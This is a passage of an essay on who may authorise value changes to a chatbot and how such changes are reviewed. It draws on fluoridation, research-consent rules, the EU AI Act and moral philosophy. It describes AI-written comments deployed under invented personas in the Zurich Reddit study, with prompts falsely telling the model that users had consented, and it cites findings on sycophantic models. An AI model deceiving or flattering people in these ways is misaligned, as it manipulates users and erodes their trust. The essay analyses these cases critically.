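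The fiercest dispute today is over whether fluoride lowers children's intelligence, which the dental examinations of the 1940s couldn't have measured. *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies, 64 of which linked more fluoride to lower IQ. None of the 74 came from the United States, and the reviewers rated 52 as having a high risk of bias. Across the studies of water with less than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, they found no association with IQ. In the three of these they considered more reliable, the estimate pointed towards harm but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Low levels of fluoride in urine were associated with slightly lower IQ. In *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* (2025), the same team defends its conclusion and stresses the results of the better studies.

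However, *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) found that among 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, those who had grown up with enough fluoride in their water did no worse on IQ tests at 16, or on tests of thinking up to the age of 80. The researchers inferred exposure from where people lived and did not measure how much fluoride anyone consumed. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, a European assessment, calls the evidence between 0.7 and 1.4 milligrams per litre inconsistent. Two reliable studies found an association with lower IQ and two didn't, and differences between families could explain a loss of 1 to 4 IQ points. A large effect at the American level therefore looks unlikely, but a very small one is hard to rule out.

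Some US politicians have moved to end or limit fluoridation without waiting for agreement. Utah ended it in May 2025, and about 43 per cent of its residents lost fluoridated water (KPCW, *A year after Utah's fluoride ban*, 2026). Florida's ban took effect the same year. By March 2026, legislators in at least 21 states had introduced bills to ban fluoride (HealthDay, *Study Warns Fluoride Bans May Raise Tooth Decay in Children*, 2026). A Kentucky House committee approved a milder bill that would let each water system decide (Louisville Public Media, *Kentucky House committee approves another effort to make water fluoridation optional*, 2026). Davie County, North Carolina, stopped fluoridation in August 2026, and officials there also argued for individual choice (Blythe, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*, 2026). But Terrell, writing in a magazine critical of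 fluoridation, complains that dental and public health groups have weakened or defeated such bills (*Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, 2026).

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. An appeals court overturned the ruling in May 2026 because of how the judge had run the case. The appeals court didn't decide whether the risk was real, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

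Stopping fluoridation is a mass intervention too, and researchers know even less about it. Cochrane found only one usable study, and the effect remained unclear. Kumar, Moss and colleagues say in *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling* that after Calgary, Canada, stopped, children's teeth got worse and their IQ scores didn't improve. A dentist in Utah told KPCW that he expects to see a difference there in five to seven years.

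*Water fluoridation today* (Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues, 2026) reports that fluoridation has reached over 400 million people in the past 20 years, about a third of the number who use ChatGPT in a week. More than eighty years after fluoridation began, officials are re-examining it because toothpaste has probably reduced the benefit and because people fear a harm that the first trial didn't test for. No approval given in 1950 could have anticipated either. A company that had good grounds for a value change would likewise need to recheck them as the world changed. The company would also be wise to leave some differences between places, since the Wisconsin study was possible only because some towns fluoridated their water years before others.

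### Five conditions applied to the update

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, argue that respect for autonomy doesn't require consent in every public health context. They propose five conditions for acting when protecting health conflicts with other values, such as liberty, privacy or justice. They were thinking of infections and screening programmes, but the conditions are general enough to try applying to the reconciliation update.

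*Effectiveness* means that the policy will probably achieve its goal. The company can't claim this for the update before a trial. Childress and colleagues think that early proposals for compulsory HIV tests for pregnant women failed all five conditions. The case for some kind of screening became much stronger once doctors knew that the drug zidovudine could keep the virus from passing to the baby. A good trial could likewise strengthen the case for encouraging reconciliation.

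*Proportionality* means that the benefits outweigh the values infringed and any other bad effects. By the invented figures used earlier, the encouragement changes what 24,000 people do each week and causes about 600 extra serious harms, or one for every 40 changed decisions. The other 39 people would have to gain a great deal to justify that, and some of them will gain nothing. The known effects of fluoridation are easier to weigh, because a cavity and a mark on a tooth are both fairly minor. The update fails this condition unless a question about safety prevents most of the harm.

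A policy can be effective and proportionate and still not be *necessary*. If paying people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment works, officials shouldn't lock them up to make sure they do. Those who want the more intrusive policy have to give good reasons for it, although they needn't try every alternative first. Some of the paper's authors think "necessity" is too strong a word. SAN's *Study finds no link between fluoride in drinking water and lower IQ* reports that critics say toothpaste and regular dental care have made fluoridation unnecessary. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues reply that fluoridated water and toothpaste add to each other's effect.

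An obvious alternative to the reconciliation update is for the model to ask, "Would you like to hear the case for getting back in touch?" The company could object that the people who most need to hear it will say no. That may be true of someone who is angry, but she can ask again next week. I think the update fails on this point even if a trial goes well.

If the company went ahead anyway, *least infringement* would require the mildest version of the change that works. The model could list the options first and mention only once that some people regret a complete break. The safeguards suggested earlier, such as a letter before a visit, would also help meet this requirement.

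*Public justification* means explaining the policy to the people it affects, with reasons they could in principle accept. An unpublished line in a system prompt fails this condition. "Families belong together" would persuade only those who already believe it, while "People who got this answer after a quarrel were less likely to regret what they did" could persuade a much wider group, if it were true. Childress and colleagues also want officials to seek the views of affected people before deciding. This is the father's best chance of a say, because although nobody can ask him about his daughter's conversation, the company can ask a group of estranged parents what they would want a chatbot to tell their children, including whether they want to be contacted at all.

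### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, offered a simpler tool in a 2007 report on public health. Its *intervention ladder* ranks policies by how much they interfere with people's choices, and requires stronger reasons for policies that interfere more. The examples in the table apply the ladder to advice about a parent.

| Rung, from the top | What the company might do |
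|---|---|
| Eliminate choice | Give everyone the encouragement, whatever they ask for |
| Restrict choice | Leave a complete break off the list of options |
| Guide choice by disincentives | Make users answer extra questions before they can see the list |
| Guide choice by incentives | Offer a free month's subscription to users who try family counselling |
| Guide choice by changing the default | Encourage reconciliation unless the user asks for the list |
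| Enable choice | Help the user to find a counsellor or write a letter |
| Provide information | Give the list, with evidence on how reconciliations turn out |
| Do nothing, or only monitor | Keep the present answer and ask users later how things went |

The update changes a default, so it is fourth from the bottom of the ladder. Fluoridation belongs near the top, because a household that objects has to buy bottled water or a filter. By this measure the update is milder. However, the ladder ranks policies by the options they leave open, so it does not measure whether a chatbot has talked someone out of an option they still have. Also, a diner who gets a side salad by default can see the chips on the menu, while a user who gets a default answer about family may not know there were other options.

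### Consent when researchers randomise communities

Nobody in Grand Rapids could decline the trial and keep drinking tap water. Trials that assign whole towns, schools or hospitals often have this problem. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, published in 2012 by an international group of researchers and ethicists, says that researchers who assign groups still have a duty to ask individuals for consent. If they have to assign the towns first, they should ask people as soon as possible afterwards, before anyone gets the intervention or gives any data.

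Like the Common Rule, the statement lets an ethics committee waive consent for a low-risk study that wouldn't be feasible without the waiver. A mayor or head teacher, whom the statement calls a gatekeeper, may be able to give permission for the community to take part, but can't consent for the people in it.

A chatbot company that randomised towns would therefore still have to ask each user for consent. It could ask in the chat, after assigning her town and before showing her the new answer, and give the list to anyone who refused. The update would probably be too risky for a waiver of consent here too.

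If the company asks users for consent and only one in ten agrees, most of a participant's friends will still have the old version, and the trial will show little about how a town's attitudes change. The company would have to accept learning less or make the intervention much safer.

Under the statement, the father becomes a participant if researchers set out to collect identifiable private information about him, for instance by asking his daughter whether he has become violent or depressed. The company would then need his consent or a waiver, which is a reason to ask her only about herself. He isn't a participant merely because she might call him.

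### Where the comparison with fluoride breaks down

The company is not a public authority. Childress and colleagues think that people who act together outside government, with private money, often have more freedom than officials, because they don't have to justify themselves to the political public. They must still respect autonomy and privacy and disclose conflicts of interest. This freedom suits a charity that hands out toothbrushes much better than a company whose advice reaches more people than any government's and which may profit if users talk to the model for longer.

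An elected legislature passed Utah's ban, and voters can elect another to repeal it. Van de Poel's framework requires this kind of approval. A company can't fine or detain anyone, so it needs less authority than a government that locks up patients, but being unable to use force doesn't give it a public mandate.

It is also harder to agree on the goal. Nearly everyone thinks tooth decay is bad, and a dentist can count decayed teeth. Muskegon's officials could see the results in Grand Rapids and want the same. If a trial showed that encouragement led to more reconciliations, many people would call that a success, but the refuge worker would first want to know what had happened in those homes. The contrast is only partial, because opponents of fluoridation also care about who decides what goes into their bodies, which figures on tooth decay can't settle.

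It also matters whether the choice is properly the user's. Childress and colleagues define paternalism as protecting or benefiting people against their express wishes. A user who only asks for advice hasn't expressed a wish yet, so one encouraging answer isn't paternalistic. But it is paternalistic for the model to keep urging her to call after she asks for the list.

The company might reply that she is too angry to choose freely, or that the estrangement hurts her father and so isn't only her business. Childress and colleagues accept that either kind of argument can sometimes succeed, but warn that officials may use them in bad faith to escape the duty to respect autonomy. For the first to succeed, her anger would have to make her choice substantially involuntary, and a woman who has thought about her father for ten years is hardly acting involuntarily. For the second, the harm to her father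 would have to be serious enough to override her liberty. Childress and colleagues also find paternalism harder to justify when it threatens a person's core values, and for many people deciding whether to forgive a parent involves those values.

Fluoride acts on teeth and leaves people free to judge the policy. Many Utahns drank fluoridated water for years, and their legislature banned fluoridation anyway. An AI's encouragement to reconcile may change the people who judge it, a problem Popper described, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval of fluoridation by people who drink the water.

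In another respect, giving advice is more respectful than fluoridating water, because the user can read the advice, disagree and do something else. Childress and colleagues recommend encouraging certain choices rather than compelling them, provided that officials also inform people, protect their privacy and earn their trust. A model's encouragement could meet that standard if it came with reasons and an acknowledgement that others disagree, but not if it were presented as neutral help.

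Finally, a user can change chatbots more easily than a household can change its water supply, so the update is less of an imposition, at least for people who know about it. But a company that relies on this point weakens its case for acting without consent, because the company, unlike a town supplying water, can vary what each user gets.

The alternatives also have to stay available. Clark reports in *After sowing distrust in fluoridated water* that Utah made fluoride supplements easier to get when it ended water fluoridation, which a state webpage called "mass public dosing". Since then, the federal Food and Drug Administration has sent notices to four businesses about their fluoride supplements for children. A user's right to choose the list would be equally fragile if the company could remove the setting at any time.

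Public health reasoning is most useful for effects that the company can't divide up person by person, such as the risk to parents and a gradual change in how a society treats estrangement. The company can ask users for their consent, but the five conditions are a good way to judge whether it may impose these effects.

### Whether any default is neutral

A defender of the update can say that the company has to choose something. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument famous in *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria must put some food first, and people will eat more of whatever it puts first. Similarly, a model that gets a question about a parent must either answer or refuse. The list of options favours the user's independence over family unity, and refusing leaves her alone with the decision. Even asking which kind of answer she wants assumes that she should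 be the one to choose. On this view, keeping the list is as much a value choice as replacing it.

Fluoridation supports the argument up to a point. Untreated water also contains fluoride. In Bartlett, Texas, the natural level was once 8 milligrams per litre, more than ten times what American authorities now recommend. A town that doesn't adjust the fluoride in its water still accepts some level of tooth decay and of fluoride, and a legislature that bans fluoridation chooses a default for every household.

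I think this argument succeeds against a company that calls its present model neutral and defends only changes to it. If the list led people to cut off parents they would later have wanted to see, the company would be responsible for that too, and would have no right to ignore the evidence merely because the list came first. The argument also shows that nobody can require every user's consent before a model has any default.

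Some defaults are still more intrusive than others. Putting fruit first in a cafeteria is less intrusive than hiding the cake, and both differ from having a waiter repeatedly urge customers to eat what their mothers would want. The list offers a user several courses of action, while the encouragement directs her towards one outcome. Both express values, but a user who disagrees with those values loses much less by receiving the list.

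The argument also gives the company no reason to prefer reconciliation. A rival that wanted its model to encourage people to leave difficult families could make the same argument, because its default would be no less neutral. To choose between the two updates, or to replace the list with either, a company needs both evidence about what happens to people who follow the advice and reasons those people could accept.

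## Who reviews and authorises the change

A company that wants its model to encourage reconciliation may have good evidence and good reasons, but at present it also decides whether they are good enough. A university researcher has to submit her plan to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, which can refuse it. Few laws require an AI company to get similar approval.

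### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule applies only to projects that meet three conditions (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The project must be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It must involve human subjects, who include people whose surroundings a researcher manipulates to learn about them. A federal department or agency that has adopted the rule must also conduct, fund or regulate the project.

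A randomised trial of the reconciliation update would probably meet the first two conditions, particularly if the company promised to publish the results. It would usually fail the third, because the company pays for its own tests and no American agency regulates them as research. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the Food and Drug Administration requires ethics review of those trials.

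Officials have considered widening the rule. *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), an article on when the rule applies, cites a 2011 proposal to cover every human study at any American institution that received some federal money for such research. A narrower 2015 proposal covered clinical trials. The government left the extension out of the final rule in 2017, saying it needed further deliberation. Even the 2011 proposal would not have covered an AI company with no federal research grants.

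Most universities do more than the rule requires. Historically, between 74 and 90 per cent of institutions promised to apply it to all their human research, regardless of who funded it. An AI company is therefore most likely to go before an ethics board when it works with a university, as OpenAI did for its trial with MIT. But a company can also run an experiment itself and let academics analyse the data, which is roughly how the Facebook study avoided full review at Cornell. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* lists "IRB laundering", or sidestepping review, among the risks of company experiments. It adds that companies' A/B tests occasionally get an internal review and rarely an ethics review.

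Extending the rule to AI companies would achieve little without enforcement. The federal office that oversees compliance closed 15 evaluations of institutions in 2016, but only four between 2017 and late 2019.

The definition of research is a bigger problem. Even under a wider rule, a company that released the update to everybody and measured nothing would need no approval, because it wouldn't be doing research. The rule would therefore favour it over a more careful company that first tested the same update on 1 per cent of users, which would have to wait for a committee's approval. A better law would require review of any value change with serious risks, whether or not the company planned a comparison.

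### The European rules on testing

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets companies test "high-risk" AI systems on people outside the laboratory before putting them on the market. Under Article 61, people must give informed consent before they take part and can leave at any time, much as under the Common Rule. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy.

It must also tell them how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded. This works for a rejected job application, which an employer can reconsider. A recommendation to call one's father is harder to reverse after the call.

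Under *Recital 141* in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, companies should also send a testing plan to the authority that supervises the market, register the test in an EU database (with some exceptions), keep to a time limit, and give vulnerable people extra protection. They should delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible.

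A trial of the reconciliation update on these terms would be much safer than a general release, but the Act doesn't require these terms for such a trial. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, applies Article 60 to high-risk systems that either have uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and exam marking, or are products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a allows national governments to permit tests of further products, including machinery. None of these categories includes general advice about parents. Article 60 also concerns tests before a system goes on the market, and ChatGPT has been on the market for years.

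The dates are awkward, because the amendments postponed some parts of the Act and left others alone:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The consent rules in Article 61 |
| 2 December 2027 | The classification rules and main requirements for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk products |

Someone testing a hiring system may therefore have to give participants an explanation and a consent form more than a year before the system has to meet the Act's standards. Until then, lawyers could also dispute whether the system legally counts as high-risk.

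The amendments may affect chatbots more through the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, the office alone now enforces the Act for systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as with ChatGPT and Claude. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to a system, impose fines, and restrict a system or withdraw it from the market. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which an openly announced change in family advice doesn't obviously break.

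### Two arguments for more oversight

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that developers need to test language models on real people, which makes the lack of rules more serious. Laboratory tests miss what nobody thought to look for, and many tests of fairness or safety don't clearly define those words. Some effects, such as lost jobs, can't show up in a test of the model alone. Forecasts don't make up for these limits, and language models are especially hard to predict because nobody fully understands how they work.

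But real-world tests create their own problems. An employee can't easily avoid a model that her employer is trying out. Companies may run tests where oversight is weakest, and they can keep what they learn to themselves. Mollen also doubts that catching harm early helps as much as van de Poel hopes. A developer can't alter a language model in response to one bad outcome as neatly as an engineer can redesign a toaster that burns people, and organisations that only rent access to a model can't alter it at all.

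Mollen is too pessimistic about a line in a system prompt, because a company can delete the line in minutes. The doubt is much more justified for changes made by training. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a year and a half later it was still trying to make its models flatter users less.

Mollen considers two remedies and thinks they are compatible. Mandatory rules let governments review a test before it begins, but risk turning ethics into form-filling. Training, guidelines and voluntary advice may make researchers care more about the people they study, but these measures offer little protection when researchers ignore them. Mandatory rules seem more urgent for a change that could reach a billion people, because users cannot check a product team's intentions.

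In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Linnet Taylor makes the broader complaint that people have become used to living in laboratories. Her examples include biometric payment systems in refugee camps and families who get free housing in return for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment. Software companies keep products in "continual beta", never quite finished, and watch how people use them.

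European regulators have responded with sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test AI under supervision. Taylor doubts that these can contain generative AI, which companies are already building into software that is hard to avoid. She also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants authorities to update the definition of experimentation to include digital tests that their subjects can't see, which would cover a secret A/B test of the reconciliation update.

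### The Zurich study on Reddit

Review can fail even where it exists. In 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

The researchers posted about 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary members' (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*). For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the invented commenters included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man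 opposed to Black Lives Matter.

In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott quotes some of the instructions. One prohibited deception but allowed the model to make up a persona and describe its past experiences, which is hard to do without deceiving anyone. Another told the model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent, although none had. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content, but their published plan allowed them to check a comment shortly after posting it.

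They also said that a university ethics committee had approved the study. A university spokesperson told Engadget that the committee had advised them to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that its recommendations weren't legally binding. The forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could follow that advice only by abandoning their design. Either the committee knew the rules and should have rejected the plan, or it gave its advice without checking what compliance would require. The moderators could have explained the rules to the committee, but they first heard of the study after it was over. They said they would have refused permission.

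The moderators made the study public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The university promised to investigate and said the committee would adopt a stricter process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

The researchers defended the study as low-risk and important. They argued that malicious groups could already use AI to persuade people on a large scale, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. Trott accepts that the subject is important, but replies that if persuasion by AI is dangerous enough to justify the study, the researchers can't assume that their own persuasion was harmless. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum without experimenting on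 unwilling people.

### Who could review a value change

The Zurich committee was more independent than a company's own staff would be, but its advice didn't bind anyone. Other reviewers have different weaknesses.

*Evolving the IRB* (2016), by Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, describes the internal review process that Facebook created for research after the 2014 scandal. Internal reviewers can see unreleased models and private data and can raise a problem before launch, but they depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI's testers noticed that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but their managers released it anyway.

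In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up committees to vet research on their customers, as universities do for research on people. The White House included similar "Privacy Review Boards" in a draft privacy law in 2015. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* explains that they would have acted as a safety valve for uses of data that people wouldn't expect from the context. Boards like these could make decisions more consistent, especially if they published their principles, but a company that appoints the members can choose people who are likely to agree with it.

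Companies can hire an outside ethics board instead. The genetic-testing company 23andMe has sent much of its research to one even when the Common Rule didn't require review, and Microsoft and Fitbit have used them for some projects. The company still pays the board, and could look for a more lenient one next time.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to having them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could check whether the model described in the company's report is the one it plans to release. How useful they are will depend on whether they are allowed to publish criticism and delay a launch, and whether they look at everyday advice as well as dangerous capabilities.

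Both companies have also asked the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on those rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people and adopted some changes. Such exercises can show whether people want encouragement to reconcile at all. They are less useful for judging rare harms, because a random thousand people will include few who have recently fled a violent parent.

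| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal board | Low | Potentially complete | Whatever management allows |
| Calo's review board | Low to moderate | Potentially complete | Whatever the company's rules allow |
| Hired ethics board | Moderate | What the company submits | A veto, if the contract gives it one |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate to high, depending on who pays | Potentially complete | None, unless the company agrees to it |
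| Public input | High, if the company doesn't choose the participants | Usually a summary or a set of questions | None |
| EU AI Office | High | It can order access | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |

None of these reviewers has everything the reconciliation update needs. The AI Office comes closest, but it has no mandate to decide whether legal advice about families is good. A company that wanted a serious review could combine several of the others by giving an outside board a contractual veto, letting embedded evaluators verify what the board reads, and paying a panel of estranged parents, adult children and refuge workers to comment. The contract should prevent the company from replacing the board after an unwelcome decision and require the company to publish the board's refusals.

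Board review would be far too slow for every edit. Routine maintenance could skip it, and an urgent correction could go out first and be reviewed afterwards. The board might also become too cautious, because people will blame it for an assault that follows an update it approved, but nobody will hear about the families a rejected update would have helped. It should therefore also have to estimate the harm of rejecting an update.

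### The file for the reconciliation update

Medicine has a useful model for the paperwork. In a challenge study, doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, for example to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues collect the ethical standards for such studies and suggest that social researchers learn from them. Adapted to the update, those standards and the lessons of Zurich lead to a file with the following contents:

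- *The change itself.* The reviewer needs the exact wording or training change, and the old and new models' answers to the same questions, including any answers that changed unexpectedly.
- *The reason for it.* This should include the company's forecasts for usage and subscriptions. If the product team expects people to talk to the model for longer, the reviewer should know before deciding whether the concern for families is sincere.
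- *The alternatives.* Challenge researchers have to show that no other method would answer the question. The company should report what it learned from invented conversations, interviews and past answers, and explain why the model can't just ask users whether they want encouragement.
- *The possible harm, in numbers.* "We found no safety issues" is not enough. The company should state the largest increase in serious harm that its evidence can't rule out, and how many people that would mean at full release.
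- *The risk to other people.* Doctors running a challenge study must keep the infection from spreading and tell volunteers about the danger to others. The company should likewise explain how it will protect the father, and warn his daughter that he could be hurt too.
- *The consent screen.* The reviewer should see it as users will, along with whatever happens when someone withdraws. A woman who leaves the trial should at least get the list of options that she missed.
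- *Objections.* The file should contain complaints from testers, counsellors and the panel in their own words. A product team's summary could easily turn "this frightened me" into "some concerns about tone".
- *Other people's rules.* If the plan depends on a school, an employer or an online community, the company should include their written permission. One email to the moderators of r/changemyview would have stopped the Zurich study.
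- *The power to stop.* The company should name the person who can halt the trial and give the reviewer the same power. It should also agree to report every departure from the plan within a few days.

Before deciding, the reviewer should spend a few hours using both versions of the model. She could ask about a father who drinks, then about one who used to hit her, and then say she has changed her mind and only wants to hear her options. If the new version keeps urging her to call him, she has grounds to refuse the change, even if the rest of the file looks good.

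## Judging whether the change was a moral improvement

Even if the outside board approves the trial, the company follows its plan, and every figure in the results is correct, somebody still has to decide whether the encouragement made things better. The therapist and the refuge worker imagined earlier may draw opposite conclusions from the same figures.

### Why consequences may not choose between values

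The bioethicist John Arras thought this difficulty defeated Dewey's project. Rydenfelt, in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, calls it the standard objection and explains it by comparison with science. A scientific hypothesis predicts that if P happens, Q will follow, and seeing Q counts in its favour. A value can lead to predictions of the same form, such as that if the model encourages reconciliation, more people will be in touch with their parents six months later. If they are, the company has confirmed a claim about cause and effect, but not that more people ought to be in touch. Arras argued that people who act on a set of values get the character and society that go with those values, but that this doesn't show they wanted the right things.

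Some of Dewey's defenders overlook the need to agree on a goal before judging results. Rydenfelt mentions one who suggested that a surgeon can evaluate her choices by how well the patient recovers. That works because everyone already agrees that the goal is recovery, but estranged families have no such agreement.

The end of slavery in the British Caribbean shows how badly people can disagree about the result of a moral experiment. In 1833 the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment", and the following year the law freed some 800,000 people, though it forced most of them to keep working for the planters as apprentices until 1838. According to *Introduction* (Gabriel, 2023), which opens a history of the period, American abolitionists judged success by whether the freed people worked more productively and whether their education, morals and religion improved.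 Defenders of slavery collected evidence of ruin and disorder. The freed people wanted fair contracts and control over their own families and worship, and some left the plantations. Anyone who judged emancipation by sugar production would have counted a woman's departure from a plantation as a failure, even though she may have seen leaving as the whole point of being free.

### Testing the ends as well as the means

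Rydenfelt replies that Arras described only half of Dewey's method. Acting on a value shows people whether they got what they wanted, and also whether it was worth wanting. Dewey thought it absurd to deny that people change their desires when they learn the results of acting on them.

Suppose the product team wants to increase contact between parents and children, and contact rises. The team then learns from the follow-up answers that much of the new contact is a weekly phone call that both people dread. It concludes that it should have aimed for contact that both people welcome, so the results have changed the team's values as well as its methods.

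This reply needs some kind of experience that can count against a goal. Rydenfelt proposes feelings, drawing on Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. A woman's dread before each call gives her a reason to judge that the calls are bad for her, and that judgement, unlike the dread, can be true or false. Feelings mislead people who are drunk, ill or very close to the person concerned, and culture shapes feelings too. Rydenfelt points out that culture also affects what scientists observe, but physics has still made progress. The dread is decent evidence against the calls if the rest of her life is going well, but much weaker evidence if she is depressed and dreads everything.

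However, the team could reject "more contact" only because it already cared whether people were glad. Dewey saw this limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his admission that judgement at some point "runs against the brute act of holding something dear". He added that people can examine even those commitments later, though not all of them at once. Dewey's account explains well how one person can learn from her mistakes. It helps less with disagreement between the therapist and the refuge worker, who may each revise their views sensibly for years and still hold different things dear.

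### Anderson on correcting the bias of the powerful

When people disagree, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks which of them is likely to be biased. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she compares moral inquiry with drug trials. Researchers use placebos and keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug so that wishful thinking doesn't distort the results. These precautions don't guarantee the truth, but they make a conclusion more reliable. People with power need similar precautions because they easily assume that arrangements that suit them also work for everyone else.

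The main example in Anderson's (2015) *Moral bias and corrective practices* is American slavery. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. Argument alone couldn't refute these claims. Anderson finds that even the Golden Rule, treating others as you would want to be treated, was largely ineffective. People's behavior was much better evidence. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved.

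Opponents of slavery could be biased too. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but thought most enslaved people should wait decades, partly to protect the slaveholders' fortunes. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts another of Anderson's examples, John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral qualms. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Asking Newton at the time whether he was comfortable with his work would have revealed nothing about whether it was right.

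Anderson also thinks that the people affected by an experiment should help to design and interpret it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares what happened after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each case, freed people fought over the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

A company could look for its own version of the escapes. At the end of the trial, it could tell both groups what the two answers were and let everyone choose which kind of advice to get from then on. If 30 per cent of the encouraged group switched to the list and only 4 per cent of the other group switched to encouragement, that would say more than a year of satisfaction scores. (People tend to keep whatever they already have, but that applies to both groups.)

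Anderson's argument has two weaknesses. Nearly everyone now knows that abolition was right, so it is a poor test of whether her method can settle open questions. Protesters can also be wrong. Many white Southerners, for example, organised against desegregation. Anderson can reply that they were defending their own power, but then we must work out who has power over whom before deciding whose protests to trust. Though this was easy on a plantation, it is often hard in a family, where a father who once terrified his daughter may now be old and lonely, and she can keep him from ever meeting his grandchildren.

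### Kitcher on progress as solving problems

The British philosopher Philip Kitcher would start with the problem people want to solve. In *Moral progress* (2021), he uses abolition and other historical examples to ask how moral progress could become more systematic, "less chancy and less bloody". He thinks of progress as moving away from problems rather than toward an ideal, much as doctors can cure diseases without knowing what a perfect body would be.

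To decide what counts as a problem, Kitcher recommends a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. He calls this method *democratic contractualism*. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* stresses that he intends it for real people, and that they have to open their hearts to one another as well as exchange arguments. (A woman shouldn't have to do this in the same room as a father who beat her, so other people would sometimes have to speak for the two of them.)

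Kitcher's approach improves the question about the update. The list of options is a problem for people who cut off a parent in anger and later regretted it, and perhaps for their parents, but not for someone who used it to leave a violent home. Encouraging everyone to stay in contact would solve the first group's problem but create one for the second, so the company should look for an answer that both groups could accept.

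Rahel Jaeggi, whom Fuerstein discusses in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, similarly understands progress as learning and problem-solving. Such views are attractive because they promise a way to criticise slavery or child labour without arrogantly treating one culture's ideals as the goal for everyone. But people need values to decide what counts as a problem. After 1834, for example, the planters' problem was how to keep control of their workers, and forced apprenticeship solved it for them.

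Kitcher would answer that the planters left the freed people out of the conversation. That is a good answer, but it relies on the moral principle that everyone affected should count. Anderson relies on much the same principle when she gives weight to escapes, and so does Dewey when he asks about the consequences for everyone. The pragmatists therefore haven't shown that we can use consequences to choose between values without making any moral assumptions.

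Most people already accept that those who live under a rule should have their complaints heard, and anyone who accepts this can learn from a trial that a value is mistaken. Someone who believes that children must honour their parents whatever happens will learn nothing from a trial. But many people who say that families should stay together also believe that staying together is usually good for the family's members, and a trial can test that belief.

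### When the model changes the people who judge it

All three replies depend on people's judgements of how the change turned out, so Popper's worry about moulding people applies to each. Experiments show that a model can influence such judgements in a single conversation.

The most relevant studies concern sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

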